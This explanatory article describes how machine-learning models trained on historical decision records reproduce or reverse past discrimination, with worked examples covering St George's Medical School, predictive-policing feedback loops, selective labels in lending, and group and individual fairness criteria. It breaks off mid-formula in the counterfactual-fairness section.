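# Algorithmic bias from historical data: how models reproduce past discrimination, how it is detected, and what practitioners know about it

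## How a model learns from past decisions, and what counts as discrimination

Algorithmic bias from historical data is a computer model's tendency to repeat the unequal treatment or unequal circumstances recorded in its training data. It arises when organisations use records of earlier decisions to build a model that helps with new ones, such as whom to hire, whom to give a loan and whose benefit claim to investigate. Such models are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in criminal justice, health care, education, employment, finance and social services. It reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk-assessment tools for decisions about defendants awaiting trial.

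An early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications, a slow job he shared with other assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened candidates and wrote rules to imitate them, hoping this would also make the screening more consistent. About three quarters of applicants were rejected at this stage, and about 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human assessors and found that the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

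The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and members of ethnic minorities then had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical-journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, says that up to 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes a test from November 1986, when Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, asked an administrator to enter the same candidate first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant a rejection. The 18-point gap happens to equal the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports from the official inquiry: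 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman.

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which published its findings in February 1988. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), the parliamentary record, quotes a minister confirming that the school accepted the allegations as proven. Accounts differ on who had known. Younge's *Figure it out* (1995) reports that the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element. Collier, however, cites an internal memo showing that the same administrator had raised the matter in 1984 and that his manager had told him to keep it confidential. Lowry and Macpherson report that many of the staff did not know what was in the program, and that those who did failed to report the bias.

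The program was, in the editorial's words, "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) treats the school's old admission files as training data, the examples from which a model learns, though Franglen did the learning himself and wrote the result down as rules. A modern algorithm does this automatically, but its success can be measured as it was at St George's, by how well it agrees with the people who made the earlier decisions.

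### From past applications to a cut-off

Suppose an employer has kept 10,000 job applications from the last ten years. Its data scientists turn each application into a row of a table. The columns that describe the applicant (degree, university, years of experience, last employer, postcode) are the features. Another column holds the label, the outcome that the model will predict. The employer wants to know whether an applicant would do the job well, but the only outcome it has on file for every applicant is whether a recruiter hired them. If the data scientists use the hiring decision in place of ability, that decision is a proxy label.

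The data scientists set some rows aside for testing and pass the rest to a learning algorithm, which looks for a function f that turns an applicant's features x into a score f(x) as close as possible to the label y. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes this as minimising the average of a loss J(f(x), y), which measures how far the score is from the label. With the usual losses, the score approximates the share of past applicants with those features whom recruiters hired. The data scientists then check the model's scores against the labels in the rows they set aside. This shows whether the model predicts recruiters' decisions on applications it was not trained on, but not whether those decisions were sound, because the test labels come from the same recruiters.

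Someone must still choose a cut-off, and the choice can change the size of a disparity. In an invented example, recruiters hired 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, all equally qualified. A model that has sex among its features and reproduces these shares gives every man with those qualifications a score of 0.40 and every woman with them 0.20. The recruiters hired men at twice the rate of women, but if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.30, all of the men get an interview and none of the women do.

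Often a person makes the final decision and may or may not follow the model's score. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes "automation bias", the tendency to believe computers or go along with their advice. Liu and colleagues, however, mention a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending employment programmes for jobseekers, which the caseworkers largely ignored.

### Four ways in which records mislead

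The term "biased data" is too broad to suggest a remedy. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates than men. He also collects more examples of women, but this doesn't help because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and new ratings from the same source have the same bias.

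Accurate records can still carry historical bias, because the circumstances they describe were unequal. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an example from hiring. A company decides that a good employee is one who is rarely late, and trains a model on its attendance records. Poorer employees live further out and depend on worse transport, so they are late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the model will give them lower scores, even where they do better than their colleagues in every other respect. The company's mistake is to treat punctuality as a measure of merit when employees' journeys to work differ so much.

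When records contain judgements about people, those judgements may be biased. This is called label bias, a systematic gap, differing by group, between the recorded label and the outcome that matters. St George's is a clear example, and the second engineer's candidate ratings are another. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, express label bias as the probability that a member of the disadvantaged group who deserves a positive label has a negative one in the records. If that group is women and the probability is 0.2, the records mark one suitable woman in five as unsuitable. Label bias can arise without a prejudiced assessor. Suresh and Guttag point out that if managers watch one group of factory workers more closely than the others, they will record more errors in that group, even if everyone makes mistakes at the same rate.

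The boundary between these two faults is not always clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies Amazon's hiring tool as a case of historical bias, in which the data accurately record an unjust world. But records of past hires also reflect recruiters' opinions of candidates, and the records alone rarely show how much of a gap comes from circumstances and how much from recruiters' judgement.

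A model may also work poorly for a group that appears too rarely in its training data. If a lender collected its data through a smartphone app, the data would include few older or poorer people, who Suresh and Guttag note are less likely to own a smartphone, and the model's predictions for them would be less certain. Sampling in proportion to the population does not fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will still supply only 5% of the examples. The best-known measurement of the problem comes from face classification. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which commercial classifiers made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Ceccon and colleagues conclude from experiments that underrepresentation contributes less to discrimination than people commonly suppose, although it gets much of the attention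 in law and standards. They also conclude that label bias combined with proxies can contribute far more.

The remaining difficulty is that some outcomes are never observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such data selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds the same pattern in school and job admissions and in bail, where judges learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release that defendant. Training on the accepted cases alone can go wrong. In an example the paper constructs, every model the decision-maker might deploy accepts only one type of applicant, and all of that type turn out well. Retraining on them pushes the model to the extreme end of its permitted range but yields no information about the other applicants. A bank that tests its model only on approved borrowers likewise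 can't tell how the model performs on the applicants it refused. The error can go in either direction, since theory shows that a model can inherit past discrimination or, under some conditions, reverse it.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove it

Deleting the column for sex or race does not prevent discrimination when other columns contain the same information. Sex and race are protected attributes, which means the law forbids discrimination based on them. Computer scientists call deleting such columns "fairness through unawareness".

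If 50 of the invented employer's 100 female applicants went to a women's college, and the data scientists delete sex but keep the name of the college, the model can separate past applicants into only two groups. Recruiters hired 10 of the 50 applicants from the women's college, so that group's score is 0.20. The other group is the 100 men and the remaining 50 women. Recruiters hired 50 of these 150, so their score is 0.33. With the cut-off still at 0.30, every man gets an interview. Deleting the column also gets interviews for the 50 women who studied elsewhere, but the 50 from the women's college still get none.

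The college is a proxy feature, an input that reveals a protected attribute without naming it. Most proxies are less obvious. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes a hiring model that favours men by favouring degrees from historically male-dominated fields and jobs in male-dominated industries. In lending, Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as proxies. Several features, such as the entries in a person's browsing history, may also reveal a protected attribute in combination even if none of them does so alone.

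Ceccon and colleagues measure the combined strength of proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. They report the model's performance as an AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the features predict the attribute perfectly. In the example above, the women's college alone gives an AUC of 0.75.

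An average of this kind can hide a feature that says little about most people and everything about a few. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore looks for the most revealing value or range of each feature and flags the feature if the group's share there reaches a threshold. A single threshold for all groups would be uneven. If the rule were 95%, a group that forms half the population would trigger it once a value was 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group that forms 3%, the figure would have to be about 614 times. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence, B, and lets the threshold follow from the group's share of the population, π:

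T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B at 19 and π at 3%, the threshold comes to about 37%.

Removing every proxy would make a model less accurate, because many proxies are also legitimate predictors of the outcome. The length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment, but it also indicates their approximate age. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet lenders treat them as acceptable. A lender can test whether a feature is a proxy, but somebody still has to decide whether to keep it.

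### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. The rough equivalents in British law are direct and indirect discrimination.

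The disparate-impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case that Black employees brought over job requirements at a power plant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act prohibits a practice that excludes Black workers and cannot be shown to relate to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress later amended the statute to require the employer to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" (quoted in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, in a dispute over a hiring cut-off score).

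The program at St George's would count as disparate treatment in these terms, since it sorted applicants by inferred race and penalised one category. A model that merely includes postcodes among its features is harder to classify. Sharma writes that one can argue this is disparate treatment if the postcode carries the same information as race. Otherwise it is a question of disparate impact, and the employer's or lender's reasons matter.

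An unequal outcome is not by itself proof of unlawful discrimination. Technical papers sometimes use "disparate impact" to mean any difference in rates between groups, but courts require more than that difference. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that caused the disparity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disparate Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act*, the defendant may then respond that the policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that an available alternative would serve the defendant's legitimate needs with less disparate impact. How readily US agencies pursue such claims has changed from one administration to the next.

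A good overall figure does not rule out discrimination. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and the school did better on this measure than most of its London peers. Younge explains that many candidates the program had marked down still got the exam grades they needed and entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. Among non-Caucasian students, 37% had entered this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students.

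## When past discrimination passes into a model, and when it does not

Whether a model trained on prejudiced decisions reproduces the prejudice depends on how it is trained on the records. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved this using a mathematical model of a prejudiced decision-maker. The popular saying "bias in, bias out" holds for some ways of training, but for others, more prejudice in the past makes the trained model more favourable to the group that suffered from it.

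The result depends on three features. First, the decision-maker holds one group to a different standard. Second, the decision-maker uses information that the data scientist never sees, such as an impression from an interview. Third, the labels are selective, meaning the files contain outcomes only for the people the decision-maker chose.

### One set of files, three models

A company receives applications from two equally able groups, A and B. In each group, a third of the applicants have a 0.3 chance of doing well in the job, a third have a 0.6 chance, and a third have a 0.9 chance. The hiring manager can tell these three types of applicant apart after an interview but writes nothing down, so the files show only which group an applicant belongs to. The manager hires everyone from group A with a chance of 0.6 or above, but only those with a 0.9 chance from group B. The company later records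 which of its new employees did well.

A data scientist could train a model on these files to predict whether the manager would hire an applicant. The manager hired two thirds of group A and one third of group B, so the model would give applicants in group A a score of 0.67 and those in group B a score of 0.33.

The data scientist could instead predict success and count everyone the manager turned away as a failure. The recorded success rates for the three thirds of group A are then 0, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.50. For group B they are 0, 0 and 0.9, which average 0.30.

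The data scientist could instead predict success using only employees' files. Half of the employees from group A have a 0.6 chance of success and half have a 0.9 chance, so their score is 0.75. The employees from group B all have a 0.9 chance, so their score is 0.9.

| What the model predicts | Files used | Score for A | Score for B | Score for B if the manager had hired from both groups at 0.6 |
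|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's decision | All applicants | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Success, counting the unhired as failures | All applicants | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Success among those hired | Employees only | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The true chance of success averages 0.60 in both groups. With a cut-off of 0.4, either of the models trained on all applicants would take everyone from A and nobody from B. With a cut-off of 0.8, the model trained on employees would take everyone from B and nobody from A. The manager's prejudice has raised B's score in this model from 0.75 to 0.90, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

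### Why the label decides the direction

Rambachan and Roth set out their argument for police searches. Each pedestrian has features X that go into the record, such as age and location, and characteristics U that the officer notices but does not record, such as behaviour. R is 1 for African Americans and 0 for whites, and Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. A find is worth 1 to the officer, and every search costs c. The officer also gets an extra payoff τ from searching an African American, which is how the model represents prejudice. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The officer searches whenever

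E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left-hand side is the chance of contraband given everything the officer knows. If c is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, the officer searches whites when that chance is at least 50% and African Americans when it is at least 30%.

As τ rises, the officer searches more African Americans, and the additional ones are less likely to be carrying anything. A model that predicts the search itself gives African Americans a higher risk score, because officers searched more of them. So does a model that counts everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, because extra searches can only add finds to the record. In a model trained only on searches, the prejudice changes who is in the training data but not what the labels mean. This model gives African Americans a lower risk score, because the extra searches succeed less often and pull the average down.

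The proof of the reversal splits the score into two parts:

E[Y | X, R, S = 1] = μ + E[D | D ≥ c − τR − μ]

Here S = 1 means that the officer searched the person, and μ is the average chance of contraband among all people with the same X and R. D is how far the officer's unrecorded information moves one person's estimate above or below that average. The second term is therefore how much the model overestimates the risk of people in general. It shrinks as τ lowers the threshold for African Americans, and disappears once τ reaches c, because the officer then searches every African American.

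In hiring, prejudice raises the threshold, so the training data include fewer people from the disfavoured group rather than more. Reversal still occurs because those who are hired are unusually strong. But greater prejudice makes the model's scores for group B less accurate, unlike in the case of the officer, where it makes the scores for African Americans more accurate. In the example, the model trained on employees overestimates group A by 0.15 and group B by 0.30. The theorem also implies that if past managers favoured a group, a model trained on the people they hired will score that group lower.

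Which result applies depends on what records the organisation has. Models trained to predict past hiring decisions or evaluators' ratings inherit bias. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) describe this strategy as common in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, which adds artificial bias to real admissions scores. Counting unselected people as negative is more typical of medicine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies records in which patients who were never tested for an illness appear as patients without it. If doctors test one group less often, a model trained on those records may underestimate how ill that group is. When a lender trains a model on its own borrowers' repayments, the bias may reverse.

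### Two studies of the same police records

Rambachan and Roth tried out their theorems on data from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York programme in which police stopped and sometimes searched people on the street. The records for 2008 to 2013 cover over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. Their simulation used only the searches, because only a search shows whether someone was carrying contraband, and it included only African Americans and non-Hispanic whites.

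They split these searches at random into two parts. On the first part, they trained a model to predict contraband from all the information available, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. They used its predictions to simulate a prejudiced officer on the second part. They treated a search as though it had never happened if the person's predicted risk fell below a threshold, which they set lower for African Americans. The simulated officer always searched half of the people, but the proportion of those searched who were African American varied from 80% to 95%. Finally, they trained the three kinds of model on the resulting data, leaving out the stated reason for the stop so that it served as U.

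As the prejudice increased, fewer African Americans fell in the top half of predicted risk under the model trained only on searches, and more did under the other two models. This confirms that the theorems, which were derived for a perfect predictor, also hold for a standard statistical method on a finite set of real records. But the simulation included only people whom real officers had already chosen to search, so we can't tell from it how such a model would treat the city's population.

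Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied that question with data from the same programme, and their result looks like the opposite. They trained a model to predict whether a search would turn up a weapon, then gave each racial group its own cut-off so that the model would target 11% of the innocent people in every group in the police records. To estimate the effect across the whole city, they reweighted the records to match the racial make-up of each precinct in census data. They estimated that the rule would still target 11% of innocent non-Hispanic whites, but 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanics and 20% of innocent white Hispanics.

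Suppose a bank has lent to people in group A with middling credit scores, but in group B only to those with excellent ones. To correct for this, its data scientists look at the borrowers in each group who repaid and set a cut-off for that group that 90% of them would pass. The cut-off for group B is too high, because many people in that group who would have repaid have ordinary scores and never got a loan. Kallus and Zhou call the bank's leniency towards group A "benefit of the doubt", and prove that under certain conditions such a correction will still disadvantage the same group.

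The two papers are compatible because they study different questions. Rambachan and Roth compare models trained after different amounts of prejudice, with no fairness correction. Kallus and Zhou ask whether a correction that equalises error rates among the people on file also equalises them among everyone else. Kallus and Zhou's estimates also assume that the recorded features and race account for who is on file, whereas reversal requires the decision-maker to know something beyond these. A bank's model could therefore produce raw scores that favour a group the bank once disfavoured, and a fairness correction based on the same files could then harm that group.

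### What the reversal depends on

Bias reversal requires outcomes to be recorded accurately. Rambachan and Roth point out that the result would not hold as stated if officers fabricated evidence against African Americans or ignored evidence against whites. Accurate recording is easier to assume for contraband or loan repayments than for success at work, which is often judged by a manager. In the hiring example, the same prejudiced manager might write the appraisals. If the manager rates more than one in six of group B's successful employees as unsuccessful, B's score falls below A's 0.75 and the reversal disappears. A poor proxy label causes the same problem without a prejudiced appraiser, as when a hospital uses the cost of a patient's care to measure the patient's need for it.

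The theorem also assumes taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker judges everyone's chances correctly but holds one group to a different standard. Rambachan and Roth show that the result still holds when judgements contain random errors, provided the errors are unrelated to the person's true outcome and follow a suitable distribution. But a prejudiced manager may instead believe a stereotype, or be worse at judging people from an unfamiliar group. Suppose the manager in the example can't tell strong applicants from weak ones in group B and hires a third of them at random. The hiring rate for B is the same as before, so the company could not tell from hiring figures alone which kind of manager it had. But those hired from B now do well 60% of the time, and the model trained on employees scores B at 0.60, below A.

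Finally, the theorem assumes a data scientist who does not correct for selection and has enough data to find the best possible predictor. If the data include few employees from group B, chance could move their score far in either direction.

Bias reversal does not make a model fair or useful. Suppose that in the example a bad hire costs the company four times what a good one brings in, so that it breaks even at a 0.8 chance of success. The model trained on employees recommends everyone from group B, who on average have only a 0.6 chance, and the company loses money. It would have done better with the model that predicts the manager's decision, which recommends nobody from B. If the manager had instead hired everyone from B, the model trained on employees would correctly score B at 0.60 and recommend nobody, while the model of the manager's decisions would recommend them all, so the company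 would do better with the model trained on employees. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) proves a general version of this result, in which the two models are equally profitable at a single level of past prejudice. Below that level the firm does better with the model that reverses bias, and above it with the model that inherits bias, so a firm with very prejudiced records may have a financial reason to use the model that repeats the prejudice.

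### When the model does not know the group

Employers and lenders often can't use race or sex as a feature. If proxy features reveal group membership perfectly, the model inherits or reverses bias just as it would if it were given the group directly. In the hiring example, the files contain no proxies, so without the group every applicant gets the same score. Equal scores remove B's disadvantage in the two models trained on all applicants, but remove B's advantage in the model trained on employees.

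Real files usually lie somewhere in between, and there the gap between groups can move either way. Rambachan and Roth give the example of a single yes-or-no feature that almost all whites have and almost no African Americans have. When officers become more prejudiced, they search additional African Americans who are less likely to be carrying contraband. If these people lack the feature, the model lowers its risk score for everyone who lacks it, and African Americans benefit. If they have the feature, the model lowers its score for everyone who has it, and most of those people are white. Proxy features therefore do not always harm the disfavoured group, and a model with access to race may in some cases discriminate less than one without it.

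### How a model's decisions shape its next records

Once a model is in use, its decisions determine which outcomes the organisation records next, and those records go into the next round of training, creating a feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop in programs that use past incidents to decide where to send police.

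Their simplest case has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn represents the crime records, with a red ball for each incident in A and a black ball for each incident in B. Every morning the police department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The officer discovers crime with a probability equal to the neighbourhood's true crime rate, so the officer is neither prejudiced nor careless. The aim is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

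If the two crime rates are equal, the correct split is half and half, but the urn does not tend toward it. The share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, A gets 60% of the patrols on average, however long the process runs. A past imbalance in the records therefore tends to persist even though the officer now reports truthfully.

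A small difference in crime rates has a larger effect. Let the rate be 10% in A and 11% in B. The probability that the next new ball is black is

11b / (10r + 11b)

where r and b are the current numbers of red and black balls. When r and b are equal this is 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, the officer also visits B more often, and the probability rises to 54.8%. It goes on rising, and in the long run B receives every patrol. The model counts B's higher crime rate again each time it sends the officer there.

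Real departments also receive reports from residents, which do not depend on where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues add these to the urn with a weight of 1 − w, leaving a weight of w for incidents that officers discover. If residents report crime at its true rate, B's long-run share of patrols x satisfies

x = 11(1 − w + wx) / [11(1 − w + wx) + 10(1 − wx)]

With equal weights, x is about 53.6%, so reports prevent the runaway in this example, though the share is still slightly too high. The error grows with the weight on discovered incidents and with the difference between the neighbourhoods, and that difference is also the reason to have such a program.

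Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy in which the department discards records in proportion to patrols. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the incidents the officer discovers in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates, the two neighbourhoods then contribute the same number of records. The department can do this without access to the inner workings of its software, since it changes only the input data.

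They tested the remedy with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379, the correct share of patrols for the busier one was 56.7%. When the urn model used only discovered incidents, it sent every patrol to that district. With the correction, it settled near the correct share. They also ran 300 simulations of a year of PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct share, but with the filtered data they fluctuated around it.

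### What happens when reporting differs between districts

The remedy relies on officers discovering crime, and residents reporting it, at its true rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by Akpinar and colleagues that drops this assumption. The earlier simulation used differences in how often victims report crimes across Bogotá's districts. Districts with low reporting received fewer predicted hot spots than their actual crime justified. The resulting harm is too little policing, and it arises even without a feedback loop.

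Semsar and colleagues also ask whether predictive programs are worse than what police did before. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under PredPol and under hot-spot policing, a simpler method that sends officers where recorded crime is densest. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. Both methods concentrated patrols over time, but PredPol's bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last beyond the simulated period. When the simulation used records of all types of crime, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what a well-known study of Oakland had found. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance is in the records, so the group it harms can differ from city to city.

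There is less evidence from real patrols. Semsar and colleagues cite a 2018 randomised trial by Brantingham and colleagues, in which either an algorithm or human analysts chose each day's hot spots. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two methods. The trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use, which is what the urn model describes.

### Lending when rejected applicants leave no record

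In lending, the feedback loop arises because a bank never finds out which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, examines how this affects a lender that tries to keep its decisions fair over many rounds.

Suppose the lender wants people who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in both groups. If it checks this only among its borrowers, it will always find a gap of zero, because every borrower got a loan. The lender might instead fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but this can also mislead. For the difference between the groups' overall repayment rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

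measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and e is the average amount by which it overestimates repayment among those rejected. Take two groups that are equally likely to repay. If the lender rejects 70% of one and 20% of the other, and overestimates repayment by 0.10 among the rejected applicants of both, it will measure a gap of 0.05 that does not exist. Equally accurate predictions for the two groups are not enough when the rejection rates differ.

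They then simulated a lender whose applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. A borrower's score rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default, while a rejected applicant's score does not change. Among applicants who would repay, the chance of getting a loan differed between the two groups by 0.30 to 0.41 under four existing learning methods, three of which were designed to limit unfairness or meet other constraints. Valdrighi and colleagues' own method kept the gap at 0.05 or less. It combines predictions for rejected applicants with a penalty that discourages the lender from completely shutting out any type of applicant. It also earned less. The lender started with 1,000 units and ended with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 under the other four methods. In a simulation of school admissions, the method did not reach the target gap of 0.05, and neither did a method with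 access to every true outcome.

The method works only if the lender sometimes accepts people it is unsure about. Computer scientists call this exploration. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes it as going against the algorithm's recommendation in order to collect data that would otherwise be missing, even though some loans will go to people who may not repay. If they default, the lender loses money and their credit records are damaged. Reweighting a bank's files will not help if it has never lent to a certain type of applicant, because the files contain no outcomes for such people.

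## The fairness criteria used to detect discrimination, and why they conflict

Fairness criteria are numerical tests of whether a model treats groups or individuals alike. An auditor can apply most of them without seeing inside the model. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the idea of such tests to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers argued over how to tell whether employment and university entrance tests were fair. Those researchers noticed that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, and they never agreed on one.

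### One lender and two groups of applicants

A lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its records mark 500 applicants in A and 300 in B as creditworthy, meaning they would repay a loan. Its model approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others in each group. Assume for now that the records cover everyone and are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
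| Creditworthy and approved | 400 | 240 |
| Creditworthy and rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Not creditworthy and approved | 100 | 140 |
| Not creditworthy and rejected | 400 | 560 |
| All approved | 500 | 380 |

Computer scientists call these counts of decisions against outcomes a confusion matrix. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant is creditworthy according to the records, and G is the applicant's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender approves a member of group A.

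Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 50% of A and 38% of B, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. An auditor can check this as soon as the lender has decided, using only the decisions and each applicant's group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out two faults in the criterion. First, the lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from A and drawing 500 names from B by lottery. Second, it rules out a perfect model, because a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 50% of A and 30% of B.

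The four-fifths rule is a looser version that compares the two rates as a ratio. The lender passes if the rate for the less successful group is at least 80% of the rate for the other:

P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(D = 1 | G = A) ≥ 0.8

Here the ratio is 0.76, so the lender fails, though it would pass with 20 more approvals in B. Hardt and colleagues take the formula from a paper by Feldman and colleagues, who connect it to the "80% rule" in legal writing. Because the rule uses a ratio, it allows larger gaps in percentage points when approvals are common. Approval rates of 90% and 75% pass, while rates of 2% and 1% fail.

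Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as an alternative. It lets approval rates differ between groups, provided that people with the same outcome have the same chance of approval:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1 this compares true positive rates, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves. With y = 0 it compares false positive rates, the share of the other applicants whom it approves. The lender satisfies equalized odds, since the rates are 80% and 20% in both groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that keeps only the first comparison, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

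P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

To check either criterion, an auditor needs an outcome for every applicant, including the rejected ones. Lenders observe outcomes only for the applicants they approved, a problem called selective labels, so they must estimate the rest.

Predictive parity compares the people whom the lender approved:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

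Each side of the equation is a positive predictive value, or PPV. In group A, 400 of the 500 approved applicants are creditworthy, which is 80%. In group B, 240 of the 380 are, which is 63%, so the lender fails this criterion. Checking it requires outcomes only for approved applicants, so a lender can use its own loan records.

Calibration applies to scores rather than decisions. If S is the score, it requires

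P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Calibration requires that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. To check this, an auditor needs scores, groups and outcomes, with enough people at each score to estimate a rate. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in each group. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. In one group, half of those approved score 0.9 and half score 0.6, while in the other they all score 0.6. If the scores are accurate for both groups, 75% of the first group's borrowers repay and 60% of the second's.

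Calibration also does little to stop a lender that wants to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of redlining, in which a bank refuses loans to whole neighbourhoods. The bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If everyone in a neighbourhood gets a score of 0.5, and half of its residents in each group repay, the scores are calibrated. The bank can then set its cut-off at 0.6 and turn away every creditworthy person there.

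### Criteria for individuals

All of these criteria compare group averages, which can match while particular people fare badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness instead, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. They assume a measure of distance, d(x, y), that gives the difference between applicants x and y for the purpose of the decision, and require

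D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) stands for the probabilities of each possible decision about x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no loan decision, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If the distance between the applicants is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A sharp cut-off breaks this rule whenever two nearly identical applicants fall on opposite sides of it, so a lender that followed the rule would have to decide some cases partly at random.

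Checking individual fairness requires the distance measure but neither outcomes nor group membership. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the measure's availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and that it should be public. Individual fairness leads to demographic parity only when the two groups are close together overall under the measure. If the measure includes wealth and one group is poorer, a lender can treat similar people alike and still approve the groups at very different rates.

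Counterfactual fairness compares each applicant with an imagined version of the same person. Kusner and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). In the notation of the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

p(ŷₐ(u) | x, a) = p(ŷₐ′(u) | x, a)

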